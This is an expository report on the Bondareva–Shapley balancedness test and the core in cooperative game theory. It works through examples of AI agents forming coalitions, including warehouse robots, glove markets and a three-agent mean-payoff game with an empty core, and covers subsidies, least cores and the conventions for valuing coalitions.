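# Does the Bondareva–Shapley balancedness test predict stable agreements among AI agents?

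## Coalitions, stable agreements and the core

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem gives the exact condition under which a group whose members can pay one another has an agreement that no subgroup would gain by leaving. It belongs to cooperative game theory, which studies players who can make binding agreements and act in groups. Olga Bondareva published the theorem in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967. Economists and political scientists have widely used its notion of stability, and computer scientists now apply it to AI agents, meaning software that pursues goals on behalf of an owner.

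Such agents have begun to deal with one another. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, describe a new layer of the economy in which agents trade and coordinate too fast, and in numbers too large, for people to supervise them directly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried something similar on a small scale in *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace like Craigslist for employees at its San Francisco office, with AI agents representing both parties to a deal. A deal between two agents is simple, since each can only take it or go without. With three or more agents, some can make a deal among themselves and leave the others out.

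Suppose three companies share a warehouse, and each has an AI agent directing its own robots. The three agents could follow a joint plan, but that plan is fragile if two of them would do better by dropping it and running their own. If every plan the three could adopt is fragile in this way, the problem is in the situation itself, and better negotiation won't fix it.

### Blocking and the core

A coalition is any non-empty set of agents who may act together, including a single agent and the set of all agents, written N and called the grand coalition. Three agents can form seven coalitions, and ten can form 1,023. A coalition blocks a proposed agreement if it has a joint move that makes every member strictly better off than under the proposal. The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can block, and an agreement in the core is stable. The core may contain many outcomes, one, or none.

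An agent that refuses its share and holds out for more blocks an agreement only if it can do better elsewhere. This idea goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth, whose *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) contains the idea of the core under the name "final settlements". HET Website's *Indeterminacy of Contract* explains that a contract in Edgeworth's sense is only a proposal, which a party can escape by "recontracting" with someone else. In the site's three-person example, Robinson proposes a trade that neither Friday nor Quixote could improve on alone, but they can both do better by trading with each other and leaving Robinson out. Because agents leave while an agreement is still a proposal, the theory can assume that agreements are binding and still ask who would leave them.

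Edgeworth's idea went undeveloped for decades. *An Outline of the History of Game Theory* credits the general concept of the core to a 1952 RAND Corporation memorandum by Shapley and to Donald Gillies's 1953 Princeton thesis. Gillies published his version in 1959, and Martin Shubik connected the core with Edgeworth's idea the same year.

One reason to expect agents to end up in the core is that a plausible bargaining procedure leads there. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes a procedure, due to Motty Perry and Philip Reny, in which any agent may at any moment propose a coalition that includes itself and payoffs for the members. If all the members accept, the coalition leaves with those payoffs and the other agents keep bargaining. Perry and Reny showed that when agents can pay one another, and the game and all its smaller subgames have non-empty cores, a certain class of equilibria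 of this procedure yields exactly the core. The result does not cover games that have no stable agreements.

Applying the core also requires deciding who the players are. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) allows either an individual agent or the provider that operates it to leave. The choice matters because, if one provider runs two of the three warehouse agents, that pair can coordinate without negotiating, and the provider may not care which of them collects the gain. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats the core as the stability condition for a federation of independently owned agents, but as a diagnostic rather than a constraint when a single party owns them all.

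### Payoffs that agents can and cannot pass on

The theorem in the title of this report applies under transferable utility (TU), the assumption that agents value a common currency equally and can pass it among themselves. A coalition S then needs only one number to describe it: v(S), the total payoff it can secure. The function v, which assigns such a number to every coalition, is the characteristic function. An allocation gives agent i a share xᵢ, and it lies in the core when two conditions hold:

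- the shares of all agents sum to v(N);
- for every coalition S, the shares of its members sum to at least v(S).

One inequality per coalition is enough because members can pay each other. If their shares add up to less than v(S), the coalition can secure v(S) for itself and divide the surplus so that every member gains. Otherwise, no division of v(S) can make all the members better off.

In Garrido-Merchán's warehouse example, agents 1 and 2 can each earn 10 alone, and agent 3 can earn 4. Agents 1 and 2 can earn 26 together, agent 3 and either of them can earn 16, and all three can earn 36. An equal split of 12 each is unstable because agents 1 and 2 receive 24 in total but could earn 26 without agent 3. The split (14, 14, 8) is stable because each agent receives more than it could earn alone, agents 1 and 2 receive 28 in total instead of 26, and agent 3 and either of them receive 22 instead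 of 16. Many other splits are also stable, and agent 3's share in them can be anything from 4 to 10.

No group of agents can do better by leaving an agreement in the core, but the agreement may still be unfair. In a second example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents each hold a left glove and a third holds a right glove. A left-right pair is worth 1, and gloves have no value otherwise. The only allocation in the core is (0, 0, 1), which gives everything to the holder of the right glove. If one left-glove holder received anything, the right-glove holder could pair with the other instead, and the two could split that amount so that both gained.

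The core can be empty. In the standard example, given by Serrano, three players divide one unit by majority vote, so any two of them can secure the whole unit and one alone can secure nothing. In any division, at least one player receives a positive amount. The other two then hold less than one unit between them, so they can join forces, take the whole unit and both gain. Every division can be blocked this way, so the core is empty. The balancedness test, the central calculation in the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, detects such cases without a search for blocking moves.

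Unlike in the majority vote, each agent in the warehouse adds more value to a larger group. Agent 3 earns 4 alone, adds 6 when it joins one partner, and adds 10 when it joins two. A game with this property is called convex, and a convex game always has a non-empty core. Teams of AI agents may well lack this property. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* assumes diminishing returns instead, because agents with overlapping skills contribute less as the team grows. Convexity then can't be used to guarantee a non-empty core. The paper finds stability immediate only in the trivial case where skills do not overlap and a team is worth exactly the sum of what its members are worth alone.

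Much of what an AI agent pursues cannot be transferred to another agent. For example, if an agent's payoff is the share of its own deliveries that arrive on time, no other agent can compensate it by giving it a few percentage points. The agents' owners may be able to pay each other instead, but only if they are willing to settle in money and an extra dollar is worth the same to each. Without such a currency, the game has non-transferable utility (NTU), and a coalition S is described by V(S), the set of payoff vectors it can achieve. A payoff vector lists one payoff for each member. S blocks an agreement if V(S) contains a vector that gives every member of S strictly more than the agreement does.

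TU is the special case in which V(S) contains every vector whose entries sum to at most v(S). Suppose two agents have only one worthwhile joint project, which pays 2 to one and 1 to the other. Under TU they can divide the total of 3 however they like, so they can also offer each other (1.5, 1.5) or (1, 2), whereas under NTU they can offer nothing better than (2, 1).

Both v(S) and V(S) also assume, as Serrano makes explicit, that the agents outside S cannot prevent S from getting what the function assigns to it. Robots that share an aisle violate this assumption. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a cautious definition called the alpha-core, in which a coalition blocks only if its move benefits all its members whatever the outsiders do. Other assumptions about outsiders can change whether an agreement counts as stable, but this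 one is enough for the examples below.

### Why a Nash equilibrium does not settle the matter

The best-known notion of stability in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each agent such that no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. It considers only deviations by single agents, so it is a poor guide to whether a joint plan will hold.

Gutierrez and colleagues give an example with two agents. In each round, agent 1 controls whether a proposition p is true, and agent 2 controls whether a proposition q is true. Both have the same goal, that p and q be true in every round. If both agents keep their propositions false forever, both fail, but the outcome is still a Nash equilibrium because neither can reach the goal by changing strategy alone, so neither has a reason to change. The game has infinitely many equilibria in which both agents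 fail. None of them is in the core, because the two agents together form a blocking coalition that can reach the goal by making both propositions true in every round. In every core outcome, both agents reach their goal.

With the cautious definition of blocking, an outcome can be in the core without being a Nash equilibrium, so the core is not simply the stricter concept. *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games* (Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to argue for a cooperative analysis. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other agent gets 0. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but it is not in the core because the two agents can block it by cooperating. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because either agent could defect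 and get 5. It is still in the alpha-core, because a defector gets only 1 if the other agent defects too, so its gain is not guaranteed.

Strong Nash equilibrium is an intermediate notion that lets coalitions deviate but still holds everyone else's strategy fixed. Gutierrez and colleagues find this assumption implausible for agents who can cooperate, since agents outside the coalition would surely respond.

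The distinction matters in practice for systems built on large language models. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies divisions of agents into teams. A division is Nash-stable if no agent would rather switch to another team, and core-stable if no group could break away with every member gaining. In general, neither property implies the other. The paper concentrates on Nash stability, partly because a computer can check it in polynomial time under the paper's assumptions. That is a reasonable starting point, but two agents in a Nash-stable division may still both gain by leaving together.

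### Games that run forever

AI agents usually act repeatedly, and the usual model for this is the concurrent game, in which agents choose actions simultaneously in each round and their choices move a shared system from state to state. The game is defined by its agents, its states, a start state, the actions available to each agent, and a transition function that gives the next state for every combination of actions. A strategy specifies an agent's action after each possible history. Once every agent has a strategy, the game follows a single infinite sequence of states, called a run. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, illustrates the model with two robots that carry oversized pallets from a left and a right loading bay. In the staging state, each robot picks a bay, while a third agent, representing other warehouse traffic, either blocks the aisle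 or leaves it clear. If the robots pick the same bay and the aisle is clear, they complete a delivery. Otherwise the system enters a recovery state, where the aisle is certain to be clear for the next attempt.

An agent's goal in such a game can be a condition on the whole run. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for such conditions. It extends ordinary logic with operators about time, including X ("in the next state"), U ("until"), F ("eventually") and G ("always"). "Every request is eventually answered" becomes G(request → F answer), and the shared goal in the two-agent example above is G(p ∧ q). For the warehouse, Najib writes GF d₁ ∧ GF d₂, where d₁ and d₂ mark deliveries from the left and the right bay. This means that at every point in the run, another delivery from each bay still lies ahead. An agent with a single LTL goal has yes/no preferences. It prefers any run that meets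 the goal to any run that does not, and is indifferent otherwise.

The other common way is to assign each state a reward for each agent and let the agent care about its mean payoff, the long-run average of its rewards. The mean payoff of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … is the lower limit, as T grows, of (r₁ + … + r_T)/T. We use the lower limit because the averages may never settle. Rewards from any finite opening stretch of the run don't affect the mean payoff. In Najib's warehouse, a delivery gives the production line it serves a reward of 4, and each visit to the recovery state gives both lines a reward of −1. If the aisle is never blocked and the robots alternate between bays, each line earns 4 every four rounds, an average of 1. If the traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can, the same alternation takes six rounds, each line nets 4 − 2 = 2, and the average drops to 1/3. No joint strategy of the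 robots can guarantee both lines more than 1/3. Under the cautious definition, a coalition deciding whether to block a proposed agreement must compare it with guarantees of this sort.

### The three-agent game

Mean payoffs allow a small game in which every possible agreement fails. It comes from Gutierrez and colleagues. Three agents begin in a state P that pays each of them −1 per round, and in every round each agent plays H or T. Three other states, R, B and Y, are absorbing, so the system never leaves one once it has entered. Each pair of agents can force one of the three, whatever the remaining agent plays:

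| Pair | Joint choice | State it forces | Pays agent 1 | Pays agent 2 | Pays agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | both play H | R | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 plays T, 3 plays H | B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | both play T | Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |

These choices account for six of the eight combinations of actions. In the other two, agent 1 plays H while the others play T, or the reverse, and the system stays in P for another round.

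A run therefore either stays in P forever or ends up in one of the three absorbing states. Time spent in P before absorption does not affect the average, so only four payoff vectors are possible, and examining four kinds of agreement is enough.

Suppose the agents agree to stay in P, where each gets −1. All three prefer every other state, and together they can move to any of them. Agents 1 and 2 can also do better on their own by playing H, which gives them 2 and 1 respectively.

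Suppose instead they agree on R, which pays (2, 1, 0). Agents 2 and 3 can force B by playing T and H. This raises agent 2's payoff from 1 to 2 and agent 3's from 0 to 1. Agent 1's payoff falls from 2 to 0, and agent 1 cannot prevent this.

If the agents agree on B, with payoffs (0, 2, 1), agents 1 and 3 can both play T and force Y. Agent 1's payoff then rises from 0 to 1 and agent 3's from 1 to 2, while agent 2's falls.

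The last outcome, Y, has payoffs (1, 0, 2). Agents 1 and 2 can block it by both playing H, which forces R. Agent 1 then rises from 1 to 2 and agent 2 from 0 to 1, while agent 3 loses. The blocking moves therefore cycle from R to B to Y and back to R, so the core is empty.

In each step of the cycle, the agent with 0 offers the agent with 1 the top payoff of 2, and both gain at the expense of the agent that had 2. The pairs abandon plans before the first round that matters, because R, B and Y are absorbing states that no pair can leave after arriving. These states also prevent the agents from taking turns, which matters for the verdict.

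The alpha-core does not account for agents who look ahead to later deviations. Agent 2 leaves R for B to earn 2 instead of 1, but agent 3, its partner in the move, then has a strong incentive to join agent 1 instead and bring about Y, where agent 2 gets 0. A prudent agent 2 might stay with R. The definition protects a coalition against anything outsiders may do, but assumes that the coalition's own members will stay in it. An empty core therefore shows that, whatever the three agents agree on, two of them could do better by deviating together. It does not show that the agents will keep switching between plans or be stuck in P. The plan they finally follow must depend on something outside the model, such as who speaks last or how far ahead they look.

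Gutierrez and colleagues prove that a mean-payoff game with one or two agents always has a non-empty core, so three is the smallest number of agents for which the core can be empty. With two agents, each has a best payoff that it can guarantee on its own, and if both play their guaranteeing strategies, both receive at least that much. Among the outcomes that leave neither worse off than this, there is one from which they cannot both gain any further, because the set of payoffs they can reach is bounded and includes its limits. Neither agent can block this outcome alone, and the pair cannot block it together. The argument fails with three agents because each pair can also guarantee its members something, and a single outcome may not satisfy all the pairs at once.

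## How to run the Bondareva–Shapley test

Three pairs of agents may together claim more than any single agreement can give. When agents can pay one another, we can check for this with arithmetic alone, by multiplying what each coalition can secure by its balancing weight, adding the results, and comparing the total with v(N), the amount there is to share.

The test uses balanced weights. Each coalition S gets a weight λ(S) of zero or more, and for each agent, the weights of the coalitions that contain it must sum to 1. With three agents, a weight of 1/2 on each pair is balanced because every agent belongs to two pairs. Dividing the agents into separate teams and giving each team a weight of 1 is also balanced because every agent belongs to exactly one team.

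Bondareva in 1963 and, independently, Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, proved that a TU game has a non-empty core if and only if every choice of balanced weights satisfies

∑ λ(S) · v(S) ≤ v(N),

where the sum runs over all coalitions. In the majority vote, each pair is worth 1 and so is the whole group. Weights of 1/2 on the three pairs give 1.5, which is more than 1, so the core is empty.

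### Why the test works

One half of the theorem is that no stable allocation exists if any balanced weights give more than v(N). To prove this, suppose a stable allocation x exists, and let x(S) be the total share of the members of S. Stability means that x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition, so ∑ λ(S)·v(S) is at most ∑ λ(S)·x(S). In the second sum, agent i's share appears once for every coalition containing i, with weights that add up to 1, so the sum equals the total of all the shares, which is v(N). Therefore, if a stable allocation exists, no balanced weights can give more than v(N).

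It is less obvious that nothing else can go wrong. The other half of the proof uses linear programming, the theory of maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Imagine a sponsor who wants to pay the agents as little as possible while leaving no coalition with a reason to walk out:

- minimise x₁ + … + xₙ
- subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

Since N is itself one of the coalitions, the sponsor needs at least v(N). The core is non-empty exactly when v(N) is enough.

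To find a lower limit on the sponsor's budget, multiply each constraint by a weight λ(S) ≥ 0 and add the results. If the weights are balanced, the left-hand sides add up to the total payout, so the payout must be at least ∑ λ(S)·v(S). Looking for the best lower limit of this kind is a second linear program, the dual of the first:

- maximise ∑ λ(S)·v(S)
- subject to the weights λ(S) being balanced.

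By the duality theorem of linear programming, the two programs have the same optimal value if both have feasible solutions. Both do here, because the sponsor can pay everyone enough to satisfy every coalition, and a weight of 1 on N alone is balanced. The smallest sufficient budget therefore equals the largest weighted total. If no balanced weights give a total above v(N), the sponsor needs only v(N), and payments that meet this minimum budget form a stable allocation.

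The lecture notes *Characterization of games with non-empty core and games with coalition structures* present the proof in this form. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) reports that Bondareva also used duality, whereas Shapley used convex cones. The two methods are closely related because both use the separating hyperplane theorem, as *The κ-core and the κ-balancedness of TU games* (2022) points out.

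Either result comes with evidence that others can check. The evidence is a stable allocation for a pass and a list of coalitions with their weights for a failure. Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues (2026) recall in *On the closest balanced game* that the list never needs more than n coalitions for n agents. Ten agents can form 1,023 coalitions, but if they have no stable agreement, a list of at most ten is enough to prove it.

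### Weights as shares of time

The weights are usually interpreted as shares of an agent's time. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, imagine that each coalition S has an activity that earns v(S) dollars if its members take part fully, and λ(S)·v(S) dollars if each of them devotes the fraction λ(S) of "himself" to it. The weights are balanced if each agent's shares add up to exactly one unit of its time. A game fails the test if the agents could earn more by spreading their time over smaller, overlapping teams than by all working together.

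Gonzalez and Grabisch (2013) point out a difficulty with this story in *Multicoalitional solutions*. Any two of the three pairs share a member, who can't work in both at once, so the pairs have to work one after another. Three half-time pairs therefore take 1.5 units of calendar time, although each agent works for only 1. Five agents in a ring, each working half-time with each neighbour, need at least 1.25 units. Gonzalez and Grabisch also find it arbitrary that all members of a coalition must give it the same share of their time.

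None of this affects the theorem, because the proof uses the weights only to add up inequalities. But the weights that expose a failure may not describe a schedule anyone could follow. Some authors instead interpret the weights as shares of a resource, which suits software agents better because an agent can divide its processing power among several tasks at once.

### The test with three agents

There are infinitely many sets of balanced weights, but only a finite number need checking. A balanced family is a set of coalitions that can all carry positive weights in a balanced way. It is minimal if no smaller family inside it is balanced, and a minimal family has only one set of balanced weights. The balanced weights form a bounded region with flat sides, so a linear quantity such as ∑ λ(S)·v(S) reaches its maximum at a corner. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2023) explain in *Minimal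 balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics* that the corners correspond to the minimal balanced families. These families depend only on the number of agents, so the same list can be used for every game of that size.

Three agents have six minimal balanced families. Five are the ways of dividing the agents into separate teams, and the sixth consists of all three pairs. Larger groups have less obvious families. With four agents, for example, the coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4} form a minimal balanced family with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3.

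For the three-agent game, we treat payoffs as money. Each pair can force a state where its members get 2 and 1, so each pair is worth 3. The three agents together are also worth 3, because the payoffs total 3 in states R, B and Y, and −3 in P. Under the cautious definition of what a coalition can secure, an agent alone is worth −1, because whatever it plays, the other two can keep the system in P. The table gives the weighted total for each family, alongside those for the warehouse and the majority vote.

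| Minimal balanced family | Weight on each | Warehouse | Majority vote | Three-agent game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 | 24 | 0 | −3 |
| {1, 2}, {3} | 1 | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 1 | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| {2, 3}, {1} | 1 | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 1/2 | 29 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| {1, 2, 3}, i.e. v(N) | 1 | 36 | 1 | 3 |

The warehouse passes because no total exceeds 36. The three-agent game fails because the total for the pairs is 4.5 and only 3 is available, so its core is empty even when the agents can pay each other. Suppose they go to R, where their payoffs are (2, 1, 0), and agent 1 gives 1 to agent 3, leaving each agent with 1. Any two agents then have 2 between them but could secure 3 by leaving. To satisfy all three pairs, x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃ must each be at least 3. Adding these gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 9, so the agents would need a total of at least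 4.5.

The first four rows of the table are unnecessary because all three games are superadditive, which means that two coalitions with no common member never lose by merging. Shapley and Shubik note that in a superadditive game only the minimal families without disjoint coalitions matter. With three agents, this leaves one inequality, v({1, 2}) + v({1, 3}) + v({2, 3}) ≤ 2v(N). For larger groups, the list of families soon becomes unmanageable, and solving the sponsor's linear program directly is easier.

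### Shortcuts for special kinds of game

Some games pass because of their structure, so they don't need to be tested. The simplest are convex games, in which an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. In a convex game, the agents can be put in any order, and paying each one what it adds to those before it gives a stable agreement. In the warehouse, the order 1, 2, 3 gives (10, 16, 10). To see why such payments are stable, suppose the members of a coalition S arrive in the same order but without the outsiders. Each member then joins the same group as before or a smaller part of it, so it adds no more than it was paid. These contributions sum to v(S), so S receives at least v(S).

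Convexity is easy to lose. Bando, Hirai and colleagues (2026), in *Cores of 3-distant convex games*, give the example of a fixed communication cost that any coalition of two or more must pay. If the cost is high enough, two agents earn less together than apart, and the game is no longer convex. The paper covers games in which convexity fails only between coalitions that differ by swapping one member for another, provided that N is worth at least as much as its members separately. For these games a single balanced family decides the matter, the one containing every coalition that leaves out exactly one agent. The condition is

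∑ᵢ [v(N) − v(N without i)] ≥ v(N).

In words, if we measure each agent's contribution by how much the total value would fall without it, the contributions must add up to at least v(N). In the warehouse they are 20, 20 and 10, which add up to 50, well above v(N) = 36. If every joint operation there cost an extra c, the contributions would stay the same and v(N) would fall to 36 − c. The core would stay nonempty until c exceeded 12, when the agents would earn more by working alone. In the three-agent game, every contribution is zero because any two agents can secure 3 without the third.

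Bando and colleagues also report that Leng and co-authors found in 2021 that the same inequality determines whether a stable agreement exists in games with "almost diminishing" returns. In these games, an agent adds less as the group it joins grows, although the first partnership may add any amount. This is useful for AI agents with overlapping skills, where convexity is implausible. Suppose one agent alone earns nothing, any two earn 8 and all three earn 13. Each agent then adds 5 to what the other two earn, and these contributions sum to 15, which is more than 13, so a stable agreement exists. If the third agent's skills overlap more, so that all three earn only 11, each contribution falls to 3 and the sum is 9, which is less than 11. The core is then empty, although adding the third agent still raises the total. Without the exemption for the first partnership, the core would be empty unless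 every team were worth exactly the sum of its members' separate worths.

Market games make up a second large class. In Shapley and Shubik's definition, each agent starts with a stock of divisible goods and has a continuous, concave utility for them, measured in money. Concavity means roughly that extra units never add more than earlier ones did. The worth v(S) is the largest total utility that the members of S can reach by redistributing their own stocks. Such games always pass, and the proof shows the balanced weights at work:

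1. Take any balanced weights, and for each coalition S find its best redistribution, which gives every member a bundle of goods.
2. Give each agent the weighted average of the bundles it would receive in the coalitions containing it.
3. These averages use up exactly the goods that the agents own, because each agent's stock enters with a total weight of 1. All the agents together can therefore carry out this redistribution.
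4. By concavity, an agent values its average bundle at least as much as the average of its values for the separate bundles.
5. Adding over all agents, this one redistribution yields at least ∑ λ(S)·v(S), so v(N) is at least as large.

Any subset of a market's traders also forms a market, so every smaller group in a market game has a stable agreement too. Shapley and Shubik call games with this property totally balanced, and they prove that every totally balanced game arises from some market. A game can pass the ordinary test without being totally balanced. In one of their examples, four agents can earn 2 together, any three can earn 1, and any two of agents 1, 2 and 3 can also earn 1. Other pairs and single agents earn nothing. Giving each agent 1/2 is stable. If agent 4 drops out, the other three are left with the majority vote, which has no stable agreement. A stable agreement can therefore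 depend on an agent that earns nothing alone or in a pair.

In a linear production game, members of a coalition pool their resources and use them in whatever way earns the most, which can be found by solving a linear program. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) traces the idea to Guillermo Owen, who showed in 1975 that these games always have a core and how to find a point in it. The first step is to solve the program for the grand coalition and note how much one more unit of each resource would add to the total, which is that resource's dual price. The second is to pay each agent the value of its resources at these prices. A smaller coalition cannot earn more than its own resources are worth at the same prices, so it has no reason to leave. The method requires solving only one program, though Owen also showed that it does not find every stable allocation.

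In *From Individual to Shared Ownership*, Yu, Araldo and colleagues (2026) simulate three data-centre operators who consider building a solar plant together, using US benchmark prices and a 20-year lifetime. Each operator's resource is its electricity demand in each hour, and the dual price of an hour is the value of one more unit of demand in it. Operators that use power when the shared plant is most valuable therefore get a larger share. With a subsidy of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, the joint plant is worth $30.113 million, which the method divides into $10.954 million, $10.698 million and $8.461 million. No operator or pair can do better on its own. But three separate plants would be worth $30.102 million in total, so cooperation adds only about $11,000 over the 20 years, less than even modest negotiating costs. Yu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the operators' workloads, which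 peak at different times but offset one another only mildly.

The guarantees for market and linear production games depend on goods and choices being divisible. *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* (2026) contrasts linear programs over continuous quantities, where the core is never empty, with programs over yes/no decisions, where it can be empty. Many decisions that AI agents make are yes/no, such as whether a robot goes to the left bay or the right one. The second step of the market argument then fails, because the average of two feasible plans may not be feasible.

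There is an even quicker check for games in which every coalition either wins 1 or gets 0, and adding members never turns a win into a loss. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) recall in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* that the core of such a game is non-empty only if some agent belongs to every winning coalition. In any stable outcome, these veto agents share the full payoff. This explains why the holder of the only right glove gets the full value of the pair, and why a majority vote among three equals has no stable outcome.

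### How far a game is from passing

A group can fail the test narrowly or badly. One way to measure the gap is by how much coalitions would have to lose by leaving for some allocation to be stable. The ε-core contains the allocations that would be stable if every coalition other than N were worth ε less, and the least core is the ε-core for the smallest ε for which it is nonempty. In the three-agent game this ε is 1. An equal split gives each pair 2, and a pair that could secure only 3 − 1 = 2 elsewhere would have no reason to leave. If the loss applies to each departing agent instead of to the coalition, 0.5 per agent is enough. Agents might well lose this much by leaving if they had to renegotiate or rebuild shared software, and the agreement could then hold despite the empty core.

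Garcia-Segador and colleagues let the reduction differ between coalitions and look for the reductions with the smallest sum of squares that make the game pass the test. In the three-agent game the pairs are interchangeable, so the reduction is again 1 for each pair.

An outside party can also pay the agents to stay together. Bachrach and colleagues define the cost of stability as the smallest payment that makes the core non-empty, where the grand coalition receives the payment only if nobody leaves. By the duality argument above, this cost is the largest weighted total minus v(N), or zero if the game passes the test. In the three-agent game it is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. The agents then share 4.5, and the only stable division gives each of them 1.5. The operator of the agents' platform could compare the cost of stability with the value it gets from their cooperation.

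*Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs* (2015) expresses the gap as a ratio, dividing the smallest sufficient payout by v(N), which here gives 4.5/3 = 1.5. The inverse of this ratio is the largest fraction of its worth that every coalition can receive at once without a subsidy. In the three-agent game, then, no unsubsidized agreement gives every pair more than two-thirds of what it could get by leaving.

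Subsidies can become very expensive as groups grow. For superadditive games in which no coalition has a negative worth, Bachrach and colleagues prove that a total payout of √n · v(N) is always enough, and that some games require nearly that much. With 100 agents, the payout could be up to ten times what the agents produce. If a coalition's worth depends only on how many members it has, twice v(N) is always enough.

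Identifying which balanced family causes the failure can show whether a subsidy is needed. Garcia-Segador and colleagues give an example of four companies that expect to earn 100 by working together. Company 1 could earn 32 alone and the other three could earn 88 as a team, for a total of 120. A subsidy of 20 would keep all four together, but they could instead split into these two groups. With payments of 32, 30, 36 and 22, no coalition would then have a reason to regroup. Splitting would not help in the three-agent game, because its failure comes from overlapping pairs. An agent can join only one pair at a time, and no division into separate teams earns more than the 3 that all three agents earn together.

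### What a pass leaves open

A game that passes the test has a stable allocation, but it may have many, as in the warehouse, and the agents have directly opposed interests over which one they adopt. One natural compromise is the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds over all possible orders of arrival. In the warehouse it gives (14⅔, 14⅔, 6⅔). Shapley (1965) showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that in a convex game this average is the centre of gravity of the core's corner points. In other games the Shapley value may not be stable. In the three-glove example it gives 1/6 to each holder of a left glove and 2/3 to the holder of the right glove, but the only stable allocation gives everything to the holder of the right glove.

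A pass also does not mean that agents who reject an unstable agreement can move straight to a stable one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined stability in terms of domination. One allocation dominates another if some coalition can secure its part of the first on its own and all its members prefer the first to the second. The core is externally stable if every allocation outside it that gives each agent at least what it could earn alone is dominated by some core allocation.

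Grabisch and Sudhölter (2020), in *Characterization of TU games with stable cores by nested balancedness*, discuss a five-agent game whose core lacks this property. The game is equivalent to a glove market in which agent 1 holds two left gloves, agent 2 holds one, and agents 3, 4 and 5 hold one right glove each. A pair is again worth 1. In every core allocation, each left glove earns the same price p and each right glove earns 1 − p. Agents 1, 3 and 4 can block the allocation (1, 1, 0, ½, ½), because it gives them 1.5 in total and they could make two pairs worth 2. But no core allocation gives all three more, because agent 1 gains only if p is above ½ and agent 4 gains only if p is below ½. The same conflict arises if agent 5 takes agent 4's place, and no other coalition can block. The agents therefore have good reason to abandon this agreement, but the first agreement they move to will also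 be unstable.

Grabisch and Sudhölter give an exact condition for external stability, which they call nested balancedness. They first replace domination with a stricter relation, in which the new allocation must also satisfy the coalitions that include outsiders. A set of inequalities much like the original test then determines whether a particular coalition can move from an allocation outside the core to one that is better in this stricter sense. There are infinitely many allocations outside the core, so Grabisch and Sudhölter sort them into finitely many groups by which coalitions receive less than their worth. They then apply a second balancedness condition to each group as a whole. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues turned the procedure into a working algorithm. The procedure is unnecessary for convex games, because Shapley had already shown in a 1965 memorandum that their cores are externally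 stable.

The theorem does not describe how agents would find a stable allocation. Whoever runs the test must know v(S) for every coalition, but the agents may know only what they and their likely partners can do. Even with full information, they may not reach a stable allocation by bargaining. The four-agent game with the majority vote inside it passes the Bondareva–Shapley test, but Perry and Reny's result does not cover it because one of its smaller groups has an empty core.

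## What a coalition is worth when outsiders can react

A coalition may not have a single worth, so even someone who knew everything about the agents might be unable to fill in v(S). Suppose two of the three warehouse agents drop the joint plan and run their own. Their earnings depend on whether the third agent keeps out of their way, competes for the same aisle or deliberately blocks it. Economists call this effect of one group's behaviour on another's payoff an externality. It gives a coalition a range of possible earnings, and someone must pick a number from that range before running the balancedness test.

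In 1963, Thrall and Lucas defined a partition function, which gives each coalition a separate worth for every way the other agents could divide into groups. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, call externalities positive if a coalition gains when two outside groups merge, and negative if it loses. Cartels create positive externalities because firms that merge cut their output, which raises the price every firm receives. Robots that coordinate to book the best time slots create negative ones. A full partition function soon becomes unmanageable. With ten agents, a coalition of two needs 4,140 values, one for each way the other eight could divide into groups. The Bondareva–Shapley test also needs a single value v(S) for each coalition S, so researchers usually make an assumption about what outsiders do and calculate v(S) from it.

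### The alpha, beta and gamma conventions

Let a be the joint strategy of coalition S, let b be the strategies of the outsiders, and let u(a, b) be the total payoff of the members of S. The three main conventions are:

| Convention | What the outsiders do | Worth of S |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | They see a, then choose the b that hurts S most | max over a of [min over b of u(a, b)] |
| Beta | They choose the most damaging b first, and S replies | min over b of [max over a of u(a, b)] |
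| Gamma | Each outsider acts alone and maximises its own payoff | u(a\*, b\*), where (a\*, b\*) is a Nash equilibrium between S, acting as one player, and the separate outsiders |

If there are several gamma equilibria, v(S) is S's payoff in the one that is best for S. The grand coalition has no outsiders, so v(N) is the same under all three conventions.

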